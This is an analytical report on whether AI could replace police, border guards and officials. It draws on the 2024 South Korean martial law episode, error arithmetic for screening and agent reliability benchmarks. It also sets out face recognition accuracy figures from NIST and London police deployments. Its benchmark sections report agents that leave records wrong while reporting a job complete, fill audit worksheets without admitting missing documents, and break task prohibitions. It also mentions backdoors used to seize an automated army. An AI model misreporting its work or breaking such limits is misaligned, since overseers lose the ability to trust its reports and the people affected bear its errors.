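# How capable AI must be to replace police, border guards, tax collectors and officials

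## Why states depend on enforcers and officials

A state acts through the people who work for it. A law against theft has little effect until a police officer arrests someone, and a tax raises no money until an office works out who owes what and collects it. In this report, "enforcers" are people who apply the state's force or the threat of it, such as police officers, border guards and prison guards, and "officials" are people who apply its rules from a desk, such as tax auditors, benefits caseworkers and licensing clerks. Governments now hand parts of both kinds of work to artificial intelligence (AI). How much more they could hand over depends on what the AI can do, how reliably it does it, and what it costs.

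Replacing enforcers and officials with AI is a political matter as well as a technical one, because people in these jobs can refuse orders, stall, leak to journalists or join the other side. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that every ruler had depended on such people. "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed," she wrote in "On Violence", in a passage quoted at the start of the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs a secret police and its informers. The only exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, because they would remove the human factor completely.

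*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the administration and put down uprisings. Those supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them. If AI that follows the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state, the dictator would no longer need them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also argues that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, in an essay that Mike Magee quotes on The Health Care Blog.

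East Germany shows roughly how many people that can take. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, opened mail, eavesdropped on critics, broke into flats and tried to disrupt opposition groups. According to the BStU, the archive of the Stasi's files, it had 91,015 full-time staff in 1988 and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, about two thirds of the total, who watched the people around them and reported on them under aliases. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a country of 16 million. That is about one person working for the Stasi for every 57 inhabitants, though the ratio is rough because some informers lived in West Germany. There was about one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants. The Stasi did not save the regime. Citizens began to occupy its offices in December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters in January 1990.

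Ordinary policing takes far fewer people, commonly a few officers per thousand inhabitants. But a large state also employs tens of thousands of people in its tax authority and hundreds of thousands in the rest of its civil service, and these officials handle most of what a government does to its citizens on a normal day.

### South Korea, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The Assembly has the constitutional power to demand that a president lift martial law, so the plan depended on stopping its members from voting. About two and a half hours later, 190 members voted to demand that he lift it, and Yoon did so about six hours after the declaration.

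*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) credits several officers who did not do as they were told. Military helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, and the troops arrived about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building but told his men to wait on the far side of a bridge. At the military counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to a search of the election commission's servers.

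The order to clear the chamber also went to Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the commander of the army's special forces. According to The Star's *South Korea's Yoon gave orders to 'drag out' MPs during martial law* (2024), Kwak told a parliamentary committee that Yoon had telephoned and told him the troops should break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak did not pass the order on, partly because it was plainly unlawful and the people who carried it out would have to answer for it later, as NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reports.

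The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) describes an opposition lawmaker's press release, which said that troops on their way to secure the election commission's servers stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. The story deserves some caution because the lawmaker had an interest in telling it. The Constitutional Court later found that soldiers at the commission had restricted access, taken the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

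Inside the Assembly, staff barricaded the doors. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park Ung, 2026), a security officer says he held on to two soldiers as they pushed past. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. He pulled it back and pointed it at her, but backed down after she asked whether he wasn't ashamed of himself. Nobody fired at the unarmed people in the way.

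Some forces did carry out their orders, though. Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, would not arrest lawmakers but sent police to block the Assembly, so some lawmakers had to climb the walls and others never got in. The Constitutional Court removed him because, as Newsday reports, he had carried out orders he knew to be unlawful. A criminal court then sentenced him to 12 years. Before the declaration, a military drone unit had also flown missions into North Korea that were meant to provoke an attack and supply a pretext. An appeals court gave Yoon 23 years for that operation on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

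Some of the restraint seems to have been part of the plan rather than coming from below. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection in February 2026 took into account efforts to hold back live ammunition and direct physical force. Yoon has appealed the sentence (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The Constitutional Court said that the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), which seems about right.

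A handful of people in key positions, one of them at an airspace desk, were enough to deprive the operation of the time it needed.

### What changes if machines do the work

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2025) uses the Korean case in an argument about automated policing. Tokson argues that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people to operate it than a traditional one, so a commander who wants a monopoly of force has fewer people to win over. At the extreme, one person in control of the system could dominate an area with no human allies.

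He also argues that soldiers in a democracy are likely to hesitate before they shoot at peaceful protesters or opposition politicians, but a machine will not, and nobody can shame it. Automation also removes the whistleblowers who might tell a newspaper what they have seen.

The rest of the argument is that AI makes surveillance cheaper. Cameras, drones and software let a government deter people as a huge police force would, without paying the wages. This makes opponents easier to find and protests harder to organise. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance.

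These claims require very different AI capabilities. Cheap surveillance needs only systems that can see and sort, which many police forces already have. Obedience matters most when the machine itself applies force, and Tokson's examples here are modest. Some Chinese patrol robots recognise a wanted person and follow them until the police arrive; others can knock a suspect over or fire a net. Shrinking the head count requires machines to do nearly the whole job, which no police force he describes has managed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2025), the law-review article behind the essay, Tokson calls the effects of today's "relatively primitive" systems subtle.

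The claim about obedience is conditional, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about AI that is aligned with the dictator's commands. They add that an enemy or an insider could seize control of an automated army through a backdoor or a cyberattack. If the army obeys whoever controls it, it would then stop obeying the ruler.

The argument only partly fits the events of that night in Seoul. A robot that can follow people down a street is far from able to drag lawmakers out of a barricaded chamber in a crowded building. Finding people would be easier to automate. The defence minister wanted to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, and the deputy head of the intelligence service declined to help. Networked cameras with face recognition, like those Tokson describes in Chinese cities, could do much of this without the deputy head. At the airspace desk, the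 outcome would have depended on how the program was designed. A program that required a stated purpose would have turned the helicopters away, as Colonel Kim did, but if a superior could override it, they would have got through at once.

Another objection is that enforcers are not the only people whose cooperation a ruler needs. The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. In the replies, one commenter argues that no practical number of robots can secure a mine or a city against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. A defender of the post answers that a government needs the population less if it draws its wealth from automated mines and factories. Neither side offers much evidence, but it is useful to distinguish dependence on enforcers from dependence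 on the population. Replacing the police would end a ruler's dependence on them without making taxpayers productive or a conquered province peaceful.

### Coercion, administration and kinds of AI

Coercion means making someone comply by force or the threat of force, as when an officer pulls a driver out of a car. Administration means keeping records and applying rules to them, as when a clerk checks an eye test and renews a driver's licence. An administrative penalty is a sanction the state imposes by changing a record, with no officer present. For example, the state can refuse to renew the licence of a driver with unpaid fines. It can block a bank account, cancel a benefit or impose a travel ban in the same way.

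Administrative penalties are important for automation because software can change a record instantly but cannot pull anyone out of a car. The more a state can punish people by changing its records, the less often it has to send officers. But a driver who loses their licence can keep driving until somebody stops the car, so these penalties often still depend on an enforcer, or on a bank or airline that agrees to apply them.

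A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the best model that a leading chatbot company sells. An established system is AI or ordinary software that is already sold and widely used, such as the camera that reads number plates at a car-park barrier. States can also use established systems for purposes beyond their everyday ones. The Moscow Metro's Sfera system lets passengers pay with their faces, and police have used it to identify people who had taken part in anti-government protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

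An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public. A clinic might run one on its own computers to summarise letters, and the developer could not switch it off remotely. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. If asked to book a trip, it searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays. An agent may run on a frontier model or on a much cheaper open-weight model that its owner has downloaded.

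### Helping with a job and taking it over

Joh (2019), in the UCLA Law Review, expected automation to help the police with their work and to replace some of it entirely. Public claims about AI in government often do not distinguish between helping officials and replacing them, and replacement itself comes in two forms.

Speeding fines can be automated to three degrees. With assistance, a camera reads the number plate and drafts the notice, and an officer looks at the photograph and decides whether to send it. With supervised replacement, the system sends the notices, and a much smaller staff checks a sample of them or the ones that drivers dispute. With full replacement, the notice takes effect and the money leaves the driver's account with no person involved. An announcement that AI "handles" a million fines a year could describe any of the three.

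A ruler's dependence on people varies greatly with whether AI assists officials or replaces them. Assistance may shrink the workforce, since each official can handle more cases, but a person still makes every decision and can refuse to. Under supervised replacement, fewer people are in a position to refuse, and they may see only a fraction of the cases. Full replacement leaves no one to refuse at that step, though people still have to build the system and keep it running. A ruler can also keep the staff and use AI to monitor them.

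Joh warned that officers would lose some of their core skills as machines took over parts of the job. If so, after some years of using AI as an aid, a force's officers could become unable to do the work without it, and a refusal to use the system would then have less effect.

Each job that enforcers and officials do raises two questions. The first is which of its tasks AI can do now, and whether it does them as an aid, under supervision or alone. The second is whether the work requires the best models in existence, perhaps even models that surpass the top human experts, or only models reliable and cheap enough to run on every case.

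## How to judge whether AI can replace the people doing a task

It makes little sense to ask whether AI could replace "the police" or "the tax office", because each of them does dozens of different things. Even a small council office that issues residents' parking permits has staff who read application forms, check addresses against a register, decide who gets a permit and deal with angry people at the counter. Software might do the address check almost perfectly and be no help at the counter. To assess any function of the state, an analyst therefore has to split it into tasks and ask the same four questions about each one:

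1. Does AI do the task well enough? The lowest level of performance at which a task can move from people to machines is its capability threshold.
2. How often does it go wrong across all the cases? An error rate of 1% means four mistakes in 400 parking permits, but 400,000 in 40 million tax returns.
3. What does it cost to check the results? If the checker has to redo the work to find the mistakes, the office saves little.
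4. Does the decision take effect without a person? If so, a mistake reaches the citizen before anyone has looked at it.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the permit office, failure might include sending one resident's details to another, and the conditions would include bad handwriting. The evidence goes out of date when the office changes the model, its instructions or the register, so the office then has to test the affected parts again. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that it cannot settle a case and passes it to a person.

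Reliability here means how consistently a system gets the same kind of task right, which is different from the hardest task it can sometimes do. A system's mistakes are either false positives, where it flags an innocent case, or false negatives, where it misses a real one.

### Searching for rare cases

Suppose a state screens 1,000,000 people to find 100 real targets. Its system catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 targets and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Only about 1 in 100 of the people flagged is a target, even though most people would call the system 99% accurate.

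The reason is the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, which here is one in 10,000. If the same system screened a million taxpayers of whom 100,000 were cheating, it would produce 99,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 11 flags out of 12 would be right. In general, if a share *b* of the population are targets, and the system catches a share *t* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of correct flags is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When targets are rare, half the flags are correct only if *f* falls to roughly the base rate, which in the first example means wrongly flagging only about one innocent person in 10,000.

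A second check can remove most of the innocent people from the list of 10,098 flagged names. If it is as accurate as the first check and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it keeps about 98 of the targets and about 100 of the innocent people, so roughly half of the remaining names are targets. A third such check would leave about 97 targets and one innocent person.

This works only if the checks are independent, and checks that read the same data often are not. The first system may have flagged a man because a clerk attached someone else's photograph to his file. A second program that reads the same file will flag him again, and a human reviewer who looks only at that file will probably agree. If a tenth of the false flags came from errors like this, the second check would leave about 1,090 innocent people on the list instead of 100.

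Running the same model twice has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how often they all fail. A useful second check needs different evidence, such as a phone call to the man's employer or a visit to his address, and that usually costs more than running the model again.

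### Work with many steps

Errors also build up within a single case. An AI agent that handles a benefit claim may have to open the file, look up the claimant's income, apply several rules, update the record and write a letter. If there are 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole claim without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 95%. An office that handles a million such claims a year would have about 395,000 claims with mistakes at 99% per step, and about 49,000 at 99.9%.

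This calculation assumes that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at the next more likely. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), which uses the same formula, calls the assumption optimistic because errors can cascade. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests it with 10 models and 23,392 attempts at tasks of various lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The long tasks were about four times as long, so the formula predicts a 33% success rate, but the model succeeded on only 22%. The paper attributes this gap to agents' tendency to stick to wrong assumptions they make early on.

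The average for the ten models fits that explanation less well. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the formula would give about 34%. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. In the benefit claim example, an agent that repaired half of its errors would complete all 50 steps about 78% of the time instead of 60%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, which seems right.

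The same reasoning applies to the length of a task. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, doubling the length of the task squares the agent's chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, which has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The best-known measure of agents' progress is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research group METR. It estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR regards its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent that completed 16-hour tasks half of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents will not follow this curve exactly,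 but an agent that does well on long tasks by this measure may still make many errors on short ones.

### Do AI agents succeed every time?

Most tests of AI report the share of tasks that a model gets right in one attempt. An agent that scores 50% might succeed every time on half of the tasks, or half of the time on every task. If each task were attempted five times, the first kind of agent would succeed every time on half of the tasks, and the second kind on about 3%. *τ-bench* (2024), a test built on simulated customer service, introduced a measure that distinguishes them by giving the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. The older measure was the chance of succeeding at least once, which suits a programmer who can test ten versions and keep the one that works, but not an office that gets only one attempt when it cancels someone's benefit.

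Several papers have since used the stricter measure on work that resembles an official's. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 office jobs, such as refunding an order, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. A simulated customer supplied further facts when the agent asked for them, and a program checked whether the agent had changed the right records and no others. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven models fill in 45 audit worksheets, eight times each, from the records of six invented companies. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer support for a bank, where they had to find the rules in 698 documents. *GRADUS* (2026) includes results for airline, retail and telecom support.

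| Test | Model | Right on one run | Right on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 runs) |
| Audit worksheets (Huang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 44.4% (8 runs) |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.8% | 31.1% (8 runs) |
| Bank support (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | at most 13.4% (4 runs) |
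| Customer service (*GRADUS*) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |

Only rows from the same test are comparable, because the number of runs differs between tests. In the office jobs, Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, is not far behind Claude Opus 5 on one run but is far behind when it must succeed in all 20. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every job, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. It did so on 47.5% of the jobs, so it does nearly half of them dependably and fails at least some of the time on the rest.

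A model can solve more tasks than another and still be less dependable. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved nine.

Officials also have to follow rules about what they must not do, and AI agents do worse on tasks with such rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers 555 tasks in customer-records software, every model scored 9 to 20 percentage points lower on the 165 tasks with prohibitions. The models broke at least one prohibition in 5% to 15% of those tasks, and even the lowest of those rates would probably lose a clerk the job.

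Whether reliability rises as fast as capability is more disputed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steeply but the combined reliability score rose only a little. In the detailed results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and the reliability score only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rewording a request still changed the result for many models. This would be a serious fault in a public office, where two people in the same position should get the same answer however they phrase their request.

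Some of that gap comes from how the Princeton team defines consistency. The team scores outcome consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, higher than agents that are right two thirds of the time. Princeton's pages for two OpenAI models, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show accuracy rising from 60.3% to 79.5% while this score rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

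An office cares more about how many tasks an agent gets right every time, and that number can rise quickly. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the jobs on all 20 runs, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 32.1% on a single run. Single-run scores are also rising fast. The best result on the bank-support test was 25.5% in March 2026, and the current leader on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max, scores 51.3%. Reliability in this sense improves with capability but lags far behind it.

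Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only if a model is always right, and current agents are far from that. They point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### Finding the mistakes

Supervised replacement gets around this if the agent's failures are easy to find. The office could accept the agent's good work and send the doubtful cases to a small staff. Agents are getting somewhat better at telling the two apart. Across pairs of airline-test tasks in which the agent got one right and one wrong, GPT-5.5 was more confident about the right one 72% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for guessing. Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement on the general-assistant tasks.

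Failures often look like finished work. Li and colleagues report that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the records. In about a tenth of the failures, on average, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting that the job was complete. The auditors who worked with Huang and colleagues found that when the documents for a procedure were missing, agents tended to fill in the worksheet with whatever they had instead of recording that they could not do the procedure, which a supervisor would want to know.

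The same audit test gives some idea of how much work checking takes. The agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes per worksheet, while the project's auditors estimated that a person would need 2 to 12 hours. These estimates leave out senior review and corrections, so the difference doesn't show how much time the agents would save overall. Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the marking criteria on average but got only 69% of its worksheets fully right, so a reviewer has to search mostly correct work for one or two errors. The agents made this harder by explaining how they reached their answers in too much detail, often in sentence fragments.

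A second AI can do some of the reviewing. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 correct a set of completed worksheets, the share that was fully right rose from 29% to 62%. That is a large improvement, but more than a third still had errors, and across the models, some worksheets came out worse than before. A person who took over from there would be checking work that two AIs had already passed, without knowing which worksheets were still wrong.

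### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that the arithmetic of rare cases prevents AI from giving dictators the control that many people expect. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the state acts, and "there's no perfect setting," Anastasopoulos says in the University of Georgia's summary of the article, *The "Calibration Dilemma"*. If the ruler sets the threshold low, the state catches more opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who become resentful and learn that obedience does not protect them. A high threshold lets real opponents go undetected and organise.

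The article's first example is a 99% accurate system screening a population in which one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat, the same odds as in the search above. Having people check the alerts would prevent some wrongful punishment, but alerts would pile up and the state would lose much of the speed that made AI attractive.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the dilemma to persist as AI improves, because dissidents will still be rare, people will adapt (for example, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home), and officials will distort the data. Officials will hide trouble when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. A regime will therefore swing between tightening its controls and suddenly loosening them, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash".

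Their main case is China during the pandemic. A "Health Code" gave each person a colour, and a red code could keep them at home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Protests against the controls broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. The case is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it looks, because the protesters were angry about lockdowns, which confined healthy people by design rather than through misclassification, and because economic strain was also pushing the government to relax the controls.

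In another incident, in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop and used an administrative penalty to do it, so poor calibration was not the problem.

If two people leave the same traces in the data and only one of them is planning a protest, no AI system, however capable, can tell them apart, and any threshold will flag both or neither. More computing power cannot recover a fact that nobody recorded. Some people decide to join a protest only an hour before it starts, so data collected earlier cannot include their decision.

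But Anastasopoulos and Lian go further, writing that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". A ruler can do a lot of damage without a perfect police state, though. The arithmetic also depends on the error rate, and the 99% figure is an assumption. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would put about 100 innocent people on the list instead of 9,999. A state might get closer to that rate by adding phone locations, bank transfers and messages to its camera footage, which would also make a second check more independent of the first.

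A list of 10,098 names is not necessarily too long to check. A force as large as the Stasi, with about 5,700 full-time staff per million inhabitants, would have fewer than two names per employee. At an hour per name, six officers could check the list in about a year. Checking does become a bottleneck if the state repeats the search every day. An hour per name would then occupy about 1,260 officers full time for every million inhabitants, a large part of an ordinary police force.

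A more lasting problem for the state is that its opponents adapt. Absolute capability, meaning how well a system performs a task in itself, is enough to read a tax form. But finding people who are hiding takes relative capability, meaning how well the system performs against whatever they use, which may include AI. A better model will not decide the outcome if the opponents can get one too. Even so, organisers who hide by leaving their phones at home and trusting only people they have met will recruit slowly, which may be enough for a ruler.

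The article also concedes that AI can identify known people in controlled settings, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review. This concession is bigger than it may seem, because some targets are already known. The South Korean defence minister's list had 14 names, and nobody needed a model to predict them. A camera search for 14 faces in a city will also produce false matches, and more of them if the images are poor, but an officer can often rule one out by looking at the photograph or asking for an identity card.

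### Who bears the errors

Even with a poor system, the ruler faces a dilemma only if he or she minds false positives. Suppose a government blocks all 10,098 flagged people from buying train tickets during the week of a party congress. It stops 99 of its 100 targets and inconveniences 1% of the population. Nearly all of the burden falls on the innocent people on the list, who have few ways to hold the government accountable without independent courts or a free press.

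Such grievances sometimes accumulate until people revolt, as Anastasopoulos and Lian would argue, but revolts can fail. In their account of Iran, street cameras didn't stop women from defying the dress code or millions from protesting in January 2026, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, killing what may have been more than 30,000 people. Repression of that kind doesn't require careful selection of targets, but it requires people who are willing to shoot. Even if a ruler tolerates false positives, his officers may not. Software that blocks a ticket removes this obstacle, because nobody has to look at the person it has wrongly flagged.

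How capable AI must be to take over a task therefore depends on who bears the errors as well as on the task. If courts can force a government to repay wrongful automated debts and voters can remove it, that government needs an accurate system or a large staff to check the system's decisions. A government that can leave the person at the ticket barrier to bear the errors could automate the same decision years earlier, using a much worse system. It would still want a far better system for watching its own generals, because failing to detect one disloyal general could bring it down.

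## Surveillance analysis

A surveillance analyst turns what cameras, phones, informers and government offices collect into something an enforcer can act on, usually a name and a place. The work divides into five tasks: identifying a known person, following a person or vehicle, reading and sorting messages, joining records from different sources, and predicting who will cause trouble. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of people for all this. Software now does most of the identification, and does it well, but there is little sign that any system can predict who will cause trouble.

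### Identifying a known person

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs of the same people, until it produces similar templates for pictures of one person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people. To search for someone, the system scores how similar the new template is to each template in a gallery and reports those that score above a threshold. These established systems don't need language or reasoning, and they are far smaller than a frontier model.

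An analyst usually needs a one-to-many search, which compares one face with a whole gallery of photographs, whereas a passport gate compares it with only one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of such searches, using photographs that the developers never see. Raising the similarity score required for a match produces more misses and fewer false matches, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-match rate. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that the leading algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% of people when one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery gave a false match.

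The results have improved since then, though the companies' announcements are vague about how much. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, came first in all of NIST's mugshot searches in August 2026, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million people. Its errors on visa and border photographs fell by more than 40% in about a year, but the company does not state the error rate before or after. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between suppliers were narrowing. A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the rankings, according to *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026).

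For a government, the number of highly accurate face recognition suppliers matters more than which one is best. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk by a scientist at the supplier ROC, reports that dozens of companies already offered top-tier accuracy, so agencies could choose by cost, support and hardware. If one supplier refuses to work for a secret police force, another can probably take its place. Face searches also need little computing power. ROC (2025) advertises a search of 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

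Klare also noted that accuracy at matching pairs of mugshots had barely changed in three years, and wondered whether some of the remaining errors were really identical twins or mislabelled photographs. Over the same period, errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera fell by more than two-thirds. That progress matters mainly for watching people who have not agreed to pose, since a police photographer can ask a suspect to face the camera.

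### Why street footage gives worse results

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, face recognition makes about one error in 1,000 attempts when people cooperate in a controlled setting, but its accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) list the reasons for the lower accuracy in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*. People on a street turn and tilt their heads, and a camera on a pole captures mostly the tops of their heads. Distance, old cameras and heavy compression leave few pixels for each face, and movement blurs the image. One advantage of video over a photograph is that the software can choose the best of many frames.

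NIST tested algorithms on video in 2015 and again in 2024. It ran the newer algorithms on the footage from the first test, so the gains came from better software rather than better cameras. The miss rates are those of the best algorithm in each year.

| Scene | People in the gallery | False matches at this setting | Missed, 2015 | Missed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
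| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Television footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

These large gains make blanket statements that face recognition fails on video look dated. NIST ran the algorithms on ordinary server processors without graphics chips and required each to search a gallery of 10,000 faces within a second on a single core. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, the algorithms still worked at 300 metres through turbulent air, though accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres.

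A real street is harder than these tests in at least one respect. The people in the footage were actors, 50 of them in the concourse, and NIST did not test detection of evasion, so the results don't show how well the software would work against someone trying to avoid it. The *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) compared nine systems on surveillance pictures of college students. The systems also had to ignore people who were not on the watchlist. They found faces reliably, but the organisers concluded that deciding whether a face was on the list needed further improvement.

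### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police forces publish unusually detailed figures on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police began using it operationally in 2020, mostly from vans. For the year to September 2025, the force reported 962 arrests (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025) and ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest (BBC News, *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*).

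The South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in 2025, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year. The force also tested cameras fixed to lampposts for six months in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests from that test, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert. Trials by the railway police and the Home Office went less well. Liang (2026) covers the railway trial in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, and Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* covers the Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead in Wales.

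| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police, calendar year 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Croydon lamppost cameras, six months | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | about 7,500 | 0 | 1 |

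(Some of the periods overlap, and the Holyhead figure counts an "arrest or disposal".)

Hardly anyone in a crowd is wanted, so a system that wrongly flagged 1% of passers-by would have produced about 35,000 false alerts in London in 2025. The actual rate was roughly one in 300,000, and the police made about 84 arrests for every false alert. Using a watchlist of only a few thousand people (up to 4,868 at Holyhead) helps keep the rate low, because each passer-by has few chances to resemble someone on it. The police can also reduce false alerts by setting a high threshold for a match, although they will then miss some of the people they want.

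It is unclear how many people on the watchlist the system misses, because outside a staged test nobody knows how many of them walk past the cameras. There are also too few false alerts to settle whether the system is fair. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, but the force said the sample was too small for this to be statistically significant. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the case of a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

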